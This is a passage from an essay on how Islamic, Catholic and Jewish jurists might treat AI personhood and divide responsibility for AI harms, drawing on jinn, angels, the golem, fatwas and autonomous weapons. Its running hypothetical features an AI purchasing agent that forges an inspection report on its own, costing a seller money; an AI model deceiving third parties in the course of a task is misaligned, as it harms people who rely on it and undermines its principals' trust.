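6. Its use is honest, transparent and properly documented.

The resolution's two recommendations are to hold specialised symposiums on AI and to study "the legal ruling regarding granting AI legal personality". It doesn't settle that question or who pays for damage, though a forged inspection report clearly breaches the sixth condition.

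The 33 papers presented at the session came from scholars in 20 countries. Eight of them denied AI a dhimma. Ashaari and colleagues count the paper by Muhammad Akram Lal al-Din of Malaysia as one of the more open of the eight, because it allowed that AI might have a limited capacity to hold rights and duties. Al-Khadir Abd al-Baqi Muhammad of Nigeria ruled out any such status and treated AI as only a technical cause of harm.

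The most direct proposal came from outside those eight. Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India raised the possibility of giving AI an artificial personality, partly out of concern for victims. Ashaari and colleagues describe the proposal as careful and largely theoretical. His paper keeps liability with the manufacturer, owner or user, so victims would not have only the AI to sue.

In April 2026 the academy's secretary general chaired a session in Fez on AI and coexistence. The council's next full session opened in Putrajaya, Malaysia, on 30 November 2026. Al-Iqtisadiah's *Abdullah Kamel Calls for Turning the International Islamic Fiqh Academy into a Financially and Administratively Sustainable Institution* reported 139 papers under seven themes, one of which was new developments in digital communication and AI. In *The Grand Mufti Takes Part in Drafting the Resolutions of the International Islamic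 Fiqh Academy in Malaysia*, Ali (2026) described committees still drafting the resolutions on 3 December, the last day of the session. The study of AI personality thus remained a recommendation.

### Three objections

Opponents of AI personality can argue that AI has no dhimma, that it has no assets, and that its makers would hide behind it. The dhimma argument is weaker than the agreement among the eight papers suggests. They infer that AI has no dhimma from its lack of intellect and choice, but a newborn lacks both and can still owe compensation for breaking a jar. Resolution 261, printed in the academy's *Academy News* (2025), makes intellect a condition only of the capacity to act.

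A jurist could say instead that only human beings have a dhimma, as the Hanafi theorists did. That would exclude AI, but also companies, which the academy accepts as legal persons. Ashaari and colleagues avoid this by arguing that a company has human representatives and a structure of responsibility, while AI is a technical system with neither. This is a better argument, but a legislature could remove the difficulty by appointing a human administrator for each AI system, as a founder does for an endowment.

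Legal personality was invented to give an owner to property that people were already managing. Existing artificial persons can own things but need people to act for them. A parish, for example, can own a roof but needs a priest to hire the roofer. AI agents have almost the opposite limitation, because they can find a roofer, compare quotes and place the order but cannot own the roof. They also have no property that needs an owner.

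An AI system's lack of assets is therefore a serious problem, because an endowment starts with property and canon 114 requires sufficient means. If an AI system became a person, it would have a dhimma but no property, and its creditors would be no better off than those of Abu Hanifa's penniless dead man. A law could require the maker or owner to pay into a fund for each system. But it could also require insurance without making the system a person, as many countries do for cars.

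The objection about makers depends on the size of the fund. If a manufacturer could put 3,000 into a fund for each van and owe nothing more, the neighbour in Case B would collect 3,000 and bear the other 7,000 himself. The academy's reason for accepting limited companies would not justify this, because he never agreed to deal with the van and nobody told him about the limit. Usmani's doubts about private companies also apply, since a manufacturer knows far more about its vans than a small shareholder knows about a public company. The objection is much weaker if the fund comes on top of the maker's and owner's liability, as al-Qasimi seems to intend.

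None of these arrangements would make the AI system accountable. Shafi'i jurists let a mosque own property but did not expect the mosque to repent, and when a parish owed money, canon lawyers looked for fault in the priest. A legal person of this kind is a fund with rules about who may spend it. Creating one for an AI system could help a victim get compensation, but it would not reduce anyone else's blame.

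### Case A with an artificial person

Under Sitiris and Busari's scheme, the AI agent might be the named defendant, but the trader would pay, so very little changes for the seller who lost 10,000.

A funded AI agent would make more difference if it accepted a price of 58,000 when the trader had set a limit of 50,000. With a dhimma, it could become the buyer itself, as a human agent can, and the seller could hold it to the bargain. This would help the seller only if the fund held 58,000. If the fund held only 3,000, the seller would be better off if the court treated the agent only as a means of conveying the trader's consent.

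In Jewish law, legal personality for the AI agent might even hurt the seller. His best claim was that the price was unfair, and the rule against unfair prices protects people who deal with a "brother". If the AI agent were the buyer and an owner in its own right, the trader's lawyer could argue that software, like the Temple treasury, is not the seller's brother. A rabbi who follows Weiss in looking past a company to its shareholders would probably look past the AI agent to the trader and let the seller cancel the sale.

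## Jinn, angels and the golem as tests of who can be accountable

A parish or a company can owe money, but jurists attribute sin to human beings. Muslims believe that jinn also answer to God, however, and Catholics believe the same of angels. Rabbis have argued for three centuries about the legal status of the golem, an artificial man. These cases bear on AI because, if only human beings can sin, no AI system will ever be accountable, however capable it becomes.

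### Jinn who heard the Qur'an

In Islamic belief, God made humans from clay, angels from light and jinn from smokeless fire. Jinn are normally invisible to people, and they have free will and can believe or disbelieve. Sura 72 of the Qur'an describes some jinn who overhear a recitation, call it wondrous and resolve to worship only God. *L'Identification des compagnons*, an edition of Ibn Hajar's fifteenth-century dictionary of the Prophet's companions, infers that these jinn understood they had obligations, since they submitted after a life of idolatry.

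Dorar's *The accountability of the jinn* collects further evidence that jinn are accountable. In the Qur'an, God says that He created jinn and humans only to worship Him (51:56), and asks both whether messengers had not come to warn them (6:130). A jinni once came to fetch the Prophet, who went with him and recited the Qur'an to the jinn. Most scholars think that all the messengers were human, so on their view jinn live under a law brought by humans. Ibn al-Qayyim reported that Muslims unanimously expect disbelieving jinn to go to hell, but scholars disagree about what happens to believing jinn. Al-Razi thought that obedient jinn earn a reward as humans do, while Abu Hanifa is said to have held that they only escape the fire. On the view attributed to Abu Hanifa, a being can have duties and face punishment without sharing the human reward.

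These claims rest on revelation. Malik (2025), in *Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī on the Existence and Nature of the Jinn*, explains that al-Razi thought reason could neither prove nor disprove that jinn exist. He believed in them because every prophet had affirmed their existence, and he treated reports of apparitions and inner whisperings only as supporting signs.

Capacity still matters, because it explains why God addressed jinn and not animals. Al-Qurtubi, commenting on 6:130, wrote that jinn can receive and understand a message. Theologians also taught that God gave humans, jinn and angels intellect as their means of learning, and that stones and animals have no duties because they lack it. Ash'arites, who base obligation on God's command alone, can do without this explanation, but Mu'tazilites need it.

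Muslims believe that jinn understand God's commands, although few people claim to have spoken to one. Anyone can talk to an AI system, and it can explain sura 72 verse by verse, but no verse or hadith places it under obligation. In one hadith the Prophet says, "I have been sent to all of creation." Al-Subki took this to include both jinn and humankind, but nobody concludes from it that camels must fast. So a Muslim who wanted to apply the hadith to machines would first have to show that they understand the message.

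Jinn are accountable without being human, so the features that define human beings need not all be conditions of accountability. This exposes a gap in *Kalām, Humans and AI*, which excludes present systems partly because they lack human reason, soul, spirit and intention. The proofs that Dorar collects depend on whether jinn can understand and obey, so the article's points about reason and intention matter more here than its general contrast between machines and people.

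### Whether understanding needs an organised body

Some people would exclude AI from accountability because it has no brain or living body. Muslim theologians had a similar argument about jinn, and al-Razi used it to test their theories of life.

The Ash'arites held that God could create life, knowledge and will in any body, even one without organs. They reasoned that life is a single quality and cannot be present in many parts at once, so each living part must have its own life. Two parts cannot depend on each other for life, because the dependence would be circular. A single atom could therefore, in principle, live, know and choose.

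The Mu'tazilites replied that life needs a solid, organised body, since living things die when something destroys their structure. The Ash'arites answered that observing this many times does not make it necessary, because God can suspend the usual course of nature. Al-Razi thought the Mu'tazilite view also conflicted with the Qur'an. If jinn and angels are solid enough to perform mighty deeds, the Mu'tazilites would have to say that people must see them, and if they are too fine to see, they should be too weak for the deeds. He left open whether jinn have ordinary bodies, bodies of a different essence or no bodies at all.

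If we apply these positions to computers, an Ash'arite cannot rule out an accountable machine on the ground that it is made of silicon or that a chip is unlike a brain. He also has no reason to think a larger model is more likely to understand, because in his view understanding never results from how parts are arranged. A Mu'tazilite can treat the machine's design as relevant, but he would still have to ask whether the machine is alive, because he considers organisation necessary but not sufficient.

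### Angels and the power to sin

Muslim theologians also disagreed about whether angels can disobey. Most philosophers thought angels are purely good and cannot do evil. Most Mu'tazilites thought angels can sin but do not. They argued that God praises the angels for not being too proud to worship Him (Qur'an 7:206), and that this praise would make no sense if they could not have been proud. Al-Hakim al-Jishumi, an eleventh-century Mu'tazilite, held that angels are under obligation and that God's help keeps them from sin.

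If a developer trained an AI system so thoroughly that it could never forge a document, the system would resemble the philosophers' angel, and by the Mu'tazilite argument it would deserve no praise for its honesty. The trader's agent in Case A did forge a document, but doing wrong does not show that a system could have chosen otherwise, since a faulty lock also fails without choosing to.

Catholic teaching has a clearer case of accountable beings, ones that can be gravely guilty without being human or having bodies. According to the Catechism, angels are purely spiritual, personal and immortal creatures with intelligence and will. The devil and the other demons are angels whom God created good and who sinned by freely and irrevocably rejecting Him. Without bodies, they had no hunger, illness or fear of injury to excuse them.

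Thomas Aquinas's account of angels limits what Catholics can conclude from AI's lack of a body. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* contrasts AI with people, who learn by living in a body among others. But Aquinas taught that angels do not learn through the senses. God gives them their ideas when He creates them, and they see at once what people have to work out step by step. So on his account, understanding does not always require bodily experience. The Vatican's contrast works better as an account of human intelligence, and as a reason not to treat AI as another version of it.

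Angels also make it harder to base responsibility on physical vulnerability, as Su does in her reading of the encyclical, because an angel cannot lose a licence or fall ill. Catholics do believe that a fallen angel has suffered a loss, by cutting itself off from God for ever. An AI system has no obvious equivalent, since its developers can retrain it or restore an earlier version.

Like one of Aquinas's angels, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that it did not gain from experience. The angel's knowledge comes from God, while the model's comes from human writing, including its mistakes. For a Catholic, the more important difference is that the model is not a spirit. Its lack of a body is the wrong objection to treating it as accountable, because angels have no bodies either.

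### The man who did not answer

The Jewish example is a being made by people. According to the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the righteous could create a world if they wished, and Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, created a man. He sent the man to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him and got no reply. Rabbi Zeira concluded that the man came from one of the fellowship, meaning either the sages or magicians, and told him to return to his dust. The passage then describes two other rabbis who study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, make a calf and eat it.

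The rabbis who told the story did not ask whether the creature had duties. Jews later called such beings "golems", and in the thirteenth century Eleazar of Worms held that a righteous person could make one but that only God could give it intelligence and speech. Older sources also treated speech as distinctively human. In the Aramaic translation of Genesis 2:7, God's breath becomes "a speaking spirit" in Adam, and Rashi wrote that people differ from animals because they have understanding and speech.

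In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Rabbi Tzvi Hirsch Ashkenazi (1660–1718), also known as the Hakham Zvi, asks whether such a man would count towards the ten people Jews need for prayers such as Kaddish. He reports a tradition that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made one.

Ashkenazi cited a verse against counting the golem in a prayer quorum, in which God says that He will be sanctified among the children of Israel (Leviticus 22:32). He also cited a rule in favour of counting him, that a person who raises an orphan is like the child's parent. The Bible calls five boys the sons of Michal, although her sister Merav bore them, and the rabbis explained that Michal had raised them. The handiwork of righteous people might likewise count as their children, which would make the golem an Israelite.

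Ashkenazi inferred that the creature could not complete a quorum from the fact that Rabbi Zeira destroyed it. If it could have, it would have had a use, and Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed it. To explain why this was not murder, Ashkenazi read Genesis 9:6, which forbids shedding human blood, as protecting "a human within a human", meaning someone who formed in a mother's womb. He noted that the verse has other interpretations.

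The argument from usefulness is fairly weak, because the creature could run errands, as when Rava sent it to Rabbi Zeira, and it was destroyed anyway. A writer in Jewish Vues calls the reasoning hardly rigorous and doubts there was a question at all, because a golem "isn't a person and certainly isn't a Jew". But Ashkenazi was asking whether that was true, and he at least gave reasons for his answer.

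### A dog on an errand, or an adult without a childhood

Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden (1697–1776) thought the answer obvious. In his responsum, which Nevins reprints, he points out that deaf-mutes, people of unsound mind and minors do not count in the quorum, although they are Jews, have at least a little understanding and are fully protected by the law against murder. He reasons that a creature with no understanding must rank lower.

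Emden then considered the objection that the creature could perhaps hear, since Rava had sent it somewhere, and that Jewish law treats a person who hears but cannot speak as fully competent. He replied that if it could hear, it would also have been able to speak, so it must have followed signs, as a dog does when trained to fetch something from somebody else. Relying on an earlier mystical book, he held that it had only the life of an animal. He concluded that it was an animal in human form, like the calf that the two rabbis ate, and that killing it was no offence.

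He added a story from his father about Elijah of Chelm. Elijah saw his golem growing and feared that it would destroy the world, so he tore off the divine name attached to its forehead. The golem scratched his face before turning back to dust.

A later authority used this story against Ashkenazi in a note about a dream, which appears in Sefaria's *Minimal Prayer-Life*. Rabbi Zeira might have destroyed the man because he was dangerous, in which case his act is not evidence about the quorum. In the dream, the writer thought a golem could clearly count. Awake, he also found a flaw in Emden's comparison with a deaf-mute. He reasoned that people are born without understanding and acquire it from others, which a child born deaf may be unable to do. A golem starts at full adult size, so it may also start with an adult's understanding, even if it cannot hear or speak.

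He still excluded it from the quorum, but his reason was that it is not subject to the commandments (*bar chiyuva*), because it has no soul that survives into the world to come to be rewarded or punished. Even if it counted as a child of the righteous man who made it, nobody should impose the commandments on it. He left open whether it might count towards the ten for grace after meals, if it could eat, since people sometimes include a child there.

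These authorities agree about the golem for reasons that apply differently to an AI system:

| Reason for excluding the golem | Who gives it | Does it apply to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| A rabbi destroyed it, so it had no use in the quorum | Ashkenazi | No, the story is about one creature |
| It did not form in a womb, so killing it is not murder | Ashkenazi | Yes, whatever its abilities |
| It gave no sign of understanding | Emden | Not in the same way, since the system answers |
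| It has only an animal's life | Emden | Even more strongly, since the system is not alive |
| It has no soul that can receive reward or punishment | The writer of the dream note | Yes, unless God gave it a soul |

### When the creature can talk

In Case A, the trader's agent replied promptly and persuasively to the seller's messages, so it would have passed the test that Rava's man failed. If Eleazar's statement about speech meant that people would never make something that converses, he was wrong.

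A few later writers have suggested that a golem that could speak and reason might count in a quorum. Most would not extend this to chatbots. They use an older argument that because parrots can talk and some people cannot, speech must stand for something else, such as intellect or free will. Sholom Dovber of Lubavitch, a Hasidic leader who died in 1920, taught that human speech reveals what is hidden in the speaker's soul. This view is consistent, but it means speech can't be used as a test, because nobody can tell from a sentence whether it came from a soul.

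Birth is easier to check. In Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans*, Yosie Levine, a biographer of Ashkenazi, summarises the ruling as covering a golem "or any other artificial life form" that did not come from a human womb, but the extension to other artificial life is Levine's. Ashkenazi used the womb to explain why Rabbi Zeira's killing of a golem was not murder, not to decide who can have duties. Because Ashkenazi had needed a verse to show this, Tzvi Hirsh Shapiro of Munkacs (1850–1913) inferred that the golem might have something human about it, and considered whether it could perform kosher slaughter.

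Adam is a difficult case for the view that a person must be born. Grossman (2024) cites a passage of the Talmud in which God gathers dust, shapes it into a golem, stretches out its limbs and blows a soul into its nostrils. Adam had no mother, yet God gave him a command and punished him for breaking it. Ashkenazi could reply that Genesis 9:6 concerns the generations after Adam. But the story suggests that a golem becomes accountable when God gives it a soul, and no engineer can arrange or verify that.

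The comparison between a golem and a computer is modern. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, named a computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute "Golem I" in 1965. The comparison is useful for asking how much resemblance to a human being matters, but a golem was supposed to live by the power of God's name, while a program runs on electricity. Arguments that exclude a golem for having too little life should therefore exclude software more easily.

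### Robots as persons and as Jews

Nevins asked in 2019 whether a robot could perform a commandment, and whether anyone could treat it as a person or as a Jew. He allowed robots to help, for example by bringing a prayer book, a prayer shawl or tefillin to someone who cannot move, just as an elephant may carry the food for an *eruv*. But only a person for whom the commandment is a sacred obligation can perform it. He applied the same rule to visiting the sick, comforting mourners and supporting the poor, so a robot that sits with a lonely patient does not fulfill its owner's duty to visit.

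Nevins called it reductive to define a person as someone born to a person. He also saw a danger in defining a person by a list of abilities, because some human beings lack any ability that might be listed. He looked instead to relationships in which persons treat one another with responsibility and reciprocity. People who cannot do this remain persons because they belong to a class of beings who can. Machines, he wrote, currently have no sense of self and no experience of obligation, concern or guilt.

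Appealing to a class makes birth matter again, because an infant belongs to the class of human beings through her parents, not through anything she does. If a single machine did become capable of guilt, Nevins's reasoning would not explain why it should have to belong to the right class before anyone recognised it. For that case, he argues separately that people can manufacture intelligence but not a soul.

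Nevins also considered the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's proposal for a computer that would describe its own awareness the way people do. He replied that such reports would not be enough for ethics, which depends on feeling responsible for other people's well-being. That reply holds up better than his remarks about what machines could do in 2019, since AI systems now talk readily about guilt and concern. But he also wrote that the distinction between people and machines "demands our active defense", so he was urging Jews to maintain the distinction as well as describing it.

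*Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024) is less strict about that boundary. It argues that Jewish sources generally separate the value of human beings from their uniqueness, so Jews could choose to think of an AI as a person without making human beings worth less. It is less optimistic about attempts to fit AI's moral agency into Jewish law.

Nevins ruled that robots do not become human beings, "much less b'nei brit", members of the covenant. Personhood and membership in the covenant are separate questions, because a non-Jew is fully a person but does not count in the quorum. Jewish law still holds non-Jews to a small set of commandments, including the bans on murder and theft. So even a correct ruling that a golem cannot complete a quorum would not prove that it could steal without guilt. To show that, a rabbi would need Emden's claim that the creature understands nothing or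 the dream writer's claim that it can receive neither reward nor punishment. A machine's behavior could provide evidence only about Emden's claim.

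## How responsibility is divided among people, and what they may not delegate

Nearly all the authorities in the three traditions treat today's AI systems as instruments, so when a system does harm, some person has to answer for it. Usually several people might be responsible. In Case A, suppose that a laboratory trained the model, a software firm turned it into a purchasing agent, the trader pays the firm a monthly fee, and nobody had ever known the agent to forge a document. The trader wanted a good price, the firm sold a popular product, and the laboratory had never heard of the seller, so each can plausibly blame the other two.

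### Accountability at each stage

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican argues that because only persons are full moral causes, people must be able to find out who is responsible for an AI process. It admits that this is hard when nobody can follow the steps by which a neural network reaches its results. It holds that human decision-makers bear the ultimate responsibility for decisions they make with AI, and that someone must be accountable at each stage. Responsibility begins with the people who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and users share it. People who give AI a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they delegated.

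Under this rule the laboratory, the firm and the trader are all responsible, each for their own decision. The laboratory answers for how it trained the model, the firm for whether it let the model write to strangers, and the trader for whether they read what it wrote. This is a sound account of blame, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. If the laboratory trained its model recklessly, the trader was still careless to leave it unsupervised, and no less so because of the laboratory's mistake.

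Money is different, because the seller lost 10,000 and can recover it only once. Here the Vatican wants regulation to keep every legal entity accountable for the use of AI and "all its consequences", which could include consequences that nobody foresaw. A company could then owe compensation even if no one who works there did anything wrong.

In paragraph 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV defines accountability as being able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, when necessary, challenge it and remedy the harm. Different people may be best placed to do each of these things. The laboratory has the best chance of explaining why the model forged a report, while the trader can return the 10,000.

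Leo worries most about decisions on people's jobs, credit, public services and reputation. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, and the clerk tells her that the system decided. The software may be biased. Leo also complains that nobody can show her mercy if nobody is responsible for the judgement, and that the appearance of neutrality makes it hard for her to object. A more accurate system would satisfy him only if a person took responsibility for its refusals.

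In paragraph 111 Leo compares developers to artists and writers, who must consider the values their work conveys, and asks them to be transparent and responsible towards the communities they affect. He supports instilling values and sound judgement in AI systems but is wary of relying on "alignment", the attempt to make AI act on human values. If a few companies choose the values, he says, their morality becomes "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". He wants open debate about the ethical frameworks and sometimes a slower pace of adoption. A laboratory that trains its model never to forge documents has made a good choice on behalf of millions of people, but by Leo's standard it must still explain to them how it makes such choices.

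The forgery that nobody foresaw is a harder case, because the Catechism blames people only for side effects they could have foreseen and avoided. But a laboratory that knows how little anyone understands its systems could foresee that its model would sometimes act unexpectedly, even if it did not foresee a forged inspection report. It could have tested the model for longer, released it to fewer customers or made it ask before sending documents. If it did all this, and the firm and the trader also took sensible precautions, nobody is to blame under Catholic teaching or Islamic law, but they still have a duty to respond. The Vatican accepts that people cannot always predict the effects of AI at the outset, and expects everyone from individual users to governments to act once the effects become clear.

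### Helping someone else do wrong

Catholic moralists have long had rules for people who contribute to someone else's wrong. According to the Catechism, people share responsibility for another's sin if they voluntarily take part in it, if they order, advise, praise or approve it, if they protect the wrongdoer, or if they fail to reveal or hinder the sin when they have a duty to.

Theologians, following Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, distinguish formal from material cooperation. Someone who helps a wrongdoer and shares his intention cooperates formally, which is always wrong. Someone who helps without sharing the intention cooperates materially, and may do so for a serious enough reason. The closer the help is to the wrongful act, and the more the wrongdoer depends on it, the more serious the reason must be. A hardware shop may sell crowbars even though some customers are burglars.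 A locksmith who opens a particular door for a man he knows to be a burglar has almost no excuse unless his life is threatened.

Suppose the trader had deliberately used the agent to forge reports. A firm that advertised its product for that purpose would be cooperating formally. The laboratory, which supplies the same model to thousands of honest businesses, is more like the hardware shop, provided it takes reasonable steps against misuse. If the firm's staff notice the forgeries in their records and keep collecting the fee, they are much closer to the locksmith, and they are also failing to hinder a wrong they could stop. People at a distance from a wrong can easily excuse themselves. Leo warns scientists, business owners and investors that if they look only at their own sector, they may deceive themselves into thinking their actions are morally neutral.

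The doctrine does not fit the original Case A, in which the agent forged the report unprompted, because people can cooperate only in a wrong committed by someone who is able to do wrong. If a human employee had forged the report, the employee would have sinned and the trader might be an accomplice. The agent is an instrument and cannot sin, so the only question is whether the trader, the firm and the laboratory were careless themselves.

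### The search for a principal

Nevins asked the same question in terms of Jewish law in his 2019 responsum. If a machine cannot be liable, liability stays with the principal, who could be the designer, manufacturer, vendor or user. He answered that the person most responsible for the specific action should be liable. With ordinary products, the maker must build something reliable, and the user must maintain it and follow the directions. Nevins saw that AI strains this arrangement because its makers intend it for circumstances they cannot predict. He argued that since human beings design, license, sell, buy and use these machines, there must surely be a doctrine of joint or several liability, under which a victim can claim from them together or separately, but he did not say where in the Talmud to find it.

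His test works well if the trader orders the forgery. It gives no clear answer when nobody foresaw the forgery, because the trader began this particular purchase but the laboratory had the most power over how the model behaves.

Jewish law also exempts people from paying for some harm they cause only indirectly, and Nevins feared that autonomous machines would let people use this exemption to escape liability. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015), an Orthodox rabbi who raised the same worry in lectures near the end of his life. Lichtenstein imagined a brilliant thief who plans a robbery using only indirect causes, so that no rabbinic court could make him pay. Some rabbis had permitted things on the Sabbath when there was a need, citing the delay between an act and its effect and the independence of automatic systems. Lichtenstein asked whether the same reasoning would now excuse damage.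 One answer is that Sabbath law depends on the process and the law of damages on the result, but he thought the problem would recur in other cases. He urged leading rabbis to use their authority to fix it. Nevins suggested that rabbis might be lenient about ritual matters, which lie between people and God, and stricter about harm to other people.

Lichtenstein was conceding that interpretation alone may leave a gap in Jewish law over who must pay as well as who is to blame. Even a new enactment might not close it. The thief in his example intends to steal, whereas nobody in Case A meant to forge a report, and a rule that makes people pay for deliberate schemes would not obviously cover a laboratory that was merely unlucky. The seller does not depend on such a rule, since he may be able to cancel an unfair sale without proving who was at fault, but a victim who had made no bargain would need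 it.

### Doctors, hospitals and the Riyadh Charter

Muslim jurists can start from medicine, where they have long had rules about treatment that fails. In one hadith, the Prophet holds anyone who practises medicine without being known for it liable for the harm they cause. Jurists concluded that a competent doctor who has the patient's permission and follows accepted practice is not liable if the treatment goes wrong.

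*Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) examines the roles that jurists have given to God, the patient and the physician. It concludes that the basic conditions for treatment are likely to stay the same: God must permit the treatment, the patient must consent to it and a competent physician must perform it. However, it argues that liability has to extend beyond the physician, with joint liability for the medical team, corporate liability for a licensing institution and liability for the AI's developers.

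Suppose software misses a tumour in a scan and the radiologist agrees with it. If she reads scans well and had good reason to trust the software, the classical rule protects her. If she can no longer judge a scan without it, she is closer to the unqualified practitioner, at least for that decision. A hospital that gave her two minutes for each scan also contributed to the mistake.

If the software fails in a way nobody could have expected, the classical rule leaves the patient without compensation. Corporate liability would help the patient only if the institution had to pay without proof of fault. Hanafi law offers a loose precedent, since the public treasury paid for some of a judge's honest mistakes.

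Muslim governments have agreed on principles for AI but have not settled how responsibility is divided. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) and the Saudi data and AI authority announced the Riyadh Charter on AI in September 2024. According to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), 53 member states approved it unanimously. ICESCO's director general, Salim AlMalik, presented it at the Doha session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in May 2025 and said ICESCO had drafted it because existing international charters did not take the values of the Islamic world into account (ICESCO, 2025). Senior scholars at the session wanted the final recommendations to include the charter, but neither of the two recommendations in Resolution 258 concerns it.

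In December 2025 ICESCO and the Saudi authority signed an agreement to carry out joint projects based on the charter. ICESCO's (2025) announcement lists the charter's principles, including fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, and "accountability and responsibility". Most of these could also appear in a secular code. A judge could not determine from the principle of accountability whether the hospital or the developer should pay for the missed tumour.

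### Killing in war

Catholic and Jewish authorities forbid people to delegate certain decisions, even if those people are willing to answer for the result. The clearest example is the decision to kill. Nevins explains that military planners describe a human being as "in the loop" if someone must authorise each use of force, "on the loop" if someone can cancel an attack, and "out of the loop" if people learn of it only afterwards.

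In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican expresses grave concern about weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention, because such weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on their use and his statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also repeats his observation that remote control has already weakened people's sense of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it.

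In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo goes further and rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He says that those who design, train, authorise and use a weapon must form a chain of responsibility that others can identify and check. Speed must not be the most important consideration, and a weapon's users must not confuse civilians with combatants. People must also be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, so that they cannot blame "the machine".

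The human control he demands is "effective, self-aware and responsible", which requires more than a signature. An officer who approves forty targets an hour from a list he cannot check hardly has effective control, even though he is in the loop.

It is unclear how much "otherwise irreversible" covers. An AI agent that deletes a company's only copy of its accounts has done something irreversible, but the phrase appears in a passage about weapons, so Leo probably meant grave and permanent harm to people.

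The best objection is that machines might do better than people. Nevins reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that human soldiers have a poor moral record, and that autonomous weapons could restrain their worst instincts. Another scholar suggested to Nevins that if such systems became more consistent than people, using them might even be a duty. Leo replies that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. A lower error rate would therefore not change his mind. A critic may respond that this recognition does not help a civilian whom a frightened soldier shoots by mistake. Leo's other argument meets this objection better. He argues that if AI makes war quicker and more impersonal, states will go to war more readily, and the extra wars could kill more people than better aim saves.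 This argument depends on a prediction, which evidence could count against.

Nevins gives both kinds of reason. He doubts that an armed robot could reliably tell a child with an ice cream from a soldier with a pistol. He also recalls the Soviet officer who, in September 1983, distrusted a false warning of five incoming American missiles and sought confirmation before raising the alarm. Better machines could weaken both points. But he also argues that without human permission for each attack there would be an "accountability gap", in which commanders might release weapons without fear of answering for the results.

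Jewish law allows a person to kill an attacker in self-defence, but a defender who could have stopped the attacker without killing him is liable for the death. Nevins therefore permits automatic defences against objects such as missiles and malware, but forbids lethal force against people unless a human directs it. He also mentions a proposal by the scholar Nadav Berman Shifman, based on Genesis 9:6. The verse says that a killer's blood shall be shed "by man", and Berman Shifman infers that only human beings may shed it. On that reading, an autonomous weapon would be unlawful even if it were accurate and someone were accountable for its use.

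### Choosing between lives in advance

A driverless car may have to choose between lives with no time to consult anybody. Nevins looks for guidance in a Talmudic dispute about two travellers, one of whom has a canteen with only enough water to get one of them to safety. Ben Petora taught that they should share the water and die together. Rabbi Akiva taught that the owner should drink, because "your life comes first". When the lord of a man's town ordered him to kill someone or die himself, Rava told the man to accept death, since he had no reason to think his own blood redder than the other man's. Ephraim Oshry, ruling in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, reconciled Akiva's and Rava's rulings by holding that people may save themselves even if this passively endangers somebody else, but may not actively kill.

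Nevins turned this into an order of priorities for cars. The car should first try to avoid danger to everyone. If it cannot avoid a collision, it should avoid death and severe injury, even if that means damaging property. If someone's life must be at risk, it should protect its own passengers. It should not swerve off the road into danger to spare a pedestrian, though it should brake or change lanes to reduce the harm.

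He also ruled that only human beings have the right to make life-and-death decisions, and that a machine should consult a person unless the delay would endanger life. In a crash, delay would always endanger life, so for cars the exception covers almost every case. People still make the decision, but years earlier, when they write the car's priorities. Responsibility then belongs to the company that set those priorities, or the government that approved them, more than to the passenger.

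Nevins forbids an automatic gun, even though it could also follow priorities that people had written in advance. The difference is that the gun selects a person to kill, while the car is not meant to hit anyone.

The Vatican welcomes AI as an aid to diagnosis but holds that decisions about a patient's treatment, and responsibility for them, must always remain with a human. This does not entitle a doctor to ignore software that is more accurate than she is. If she overrides it out of pride and the patient suffers, she is at fault, because the decision was hers to make.

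### Who may issue a fatwa

Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how Muslim jurists debated earlier machines, including whether Muslims could rely on reports of the new moon sent by telegraph and whether loudspeakers could be used in prayer. One South Asian Hanafi mufti, a scholar who issues religious rulings, at first held that a loudspeaker invalidated the prayer, and later allowed it while discouraging its use. Those machines only carried a person's words, but AI raises the question of whether a machine can replace the mufti.

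The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi compared the mufti to a translator who conveys a patron's meaning to people who do not understand the patron's speech. If a mufti did only this, accuracy would be enough, and a good enough program could do the job. But other classical works call the mufti a signatory for God and an heir of the prophets, and a signatory has to be someone who can take responsibility for what he signs.

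*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested the first of these qualities, competence. It covers several schools of Islamic law because their methods can lead to different valid answers to the same question, and it claims to be the first benchmark to do so across the law's major areas. Besides memory, it tests whether a model can, for example, identify the reason behind a ruling or extend a ruling by analogy to a case that the classical books never discussed.

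The models performed poorly, and giving them worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. The researchers found worrying patterns in how the models' confidence related to what they made up, and open-source models performed very differently from closed ones. For someone seeking religious guidance, a confident fabrication is the worst of these faults, because a lay reader cannot detect it.

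These findings justify caution about the models available early in 2026. They are a weak basis for a permanent ban, since models have improved quickly in other fields and may soon do well on the same test.

Answerability is a firmer basis, but it would not be enough by itself, because an ignorant man who is willing to answer for his rulings is still not a mufti. Jurists require both competence and answerability, and better software can supply only competence. A qualified mufti may therefore use AI to search the books and draft an answer, as muftis already consult doctors about medical facts, provided that he checks the answer and issues it as his own. If he signs it without reading it, he is in the same position as the officer with forty targets an hour.

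In a hadith, the Prophet says that when someone receives a ruling given without knowledge, the sin is on the person who gave it. A questioner who asks a chatbot instead of a mufti loses this protection, because no person gives the ruling. A believer who acts on a mistaken ruling from a chatbot may have a complaint against the company that offered it, but cannot tell God that they relied on a scholar.
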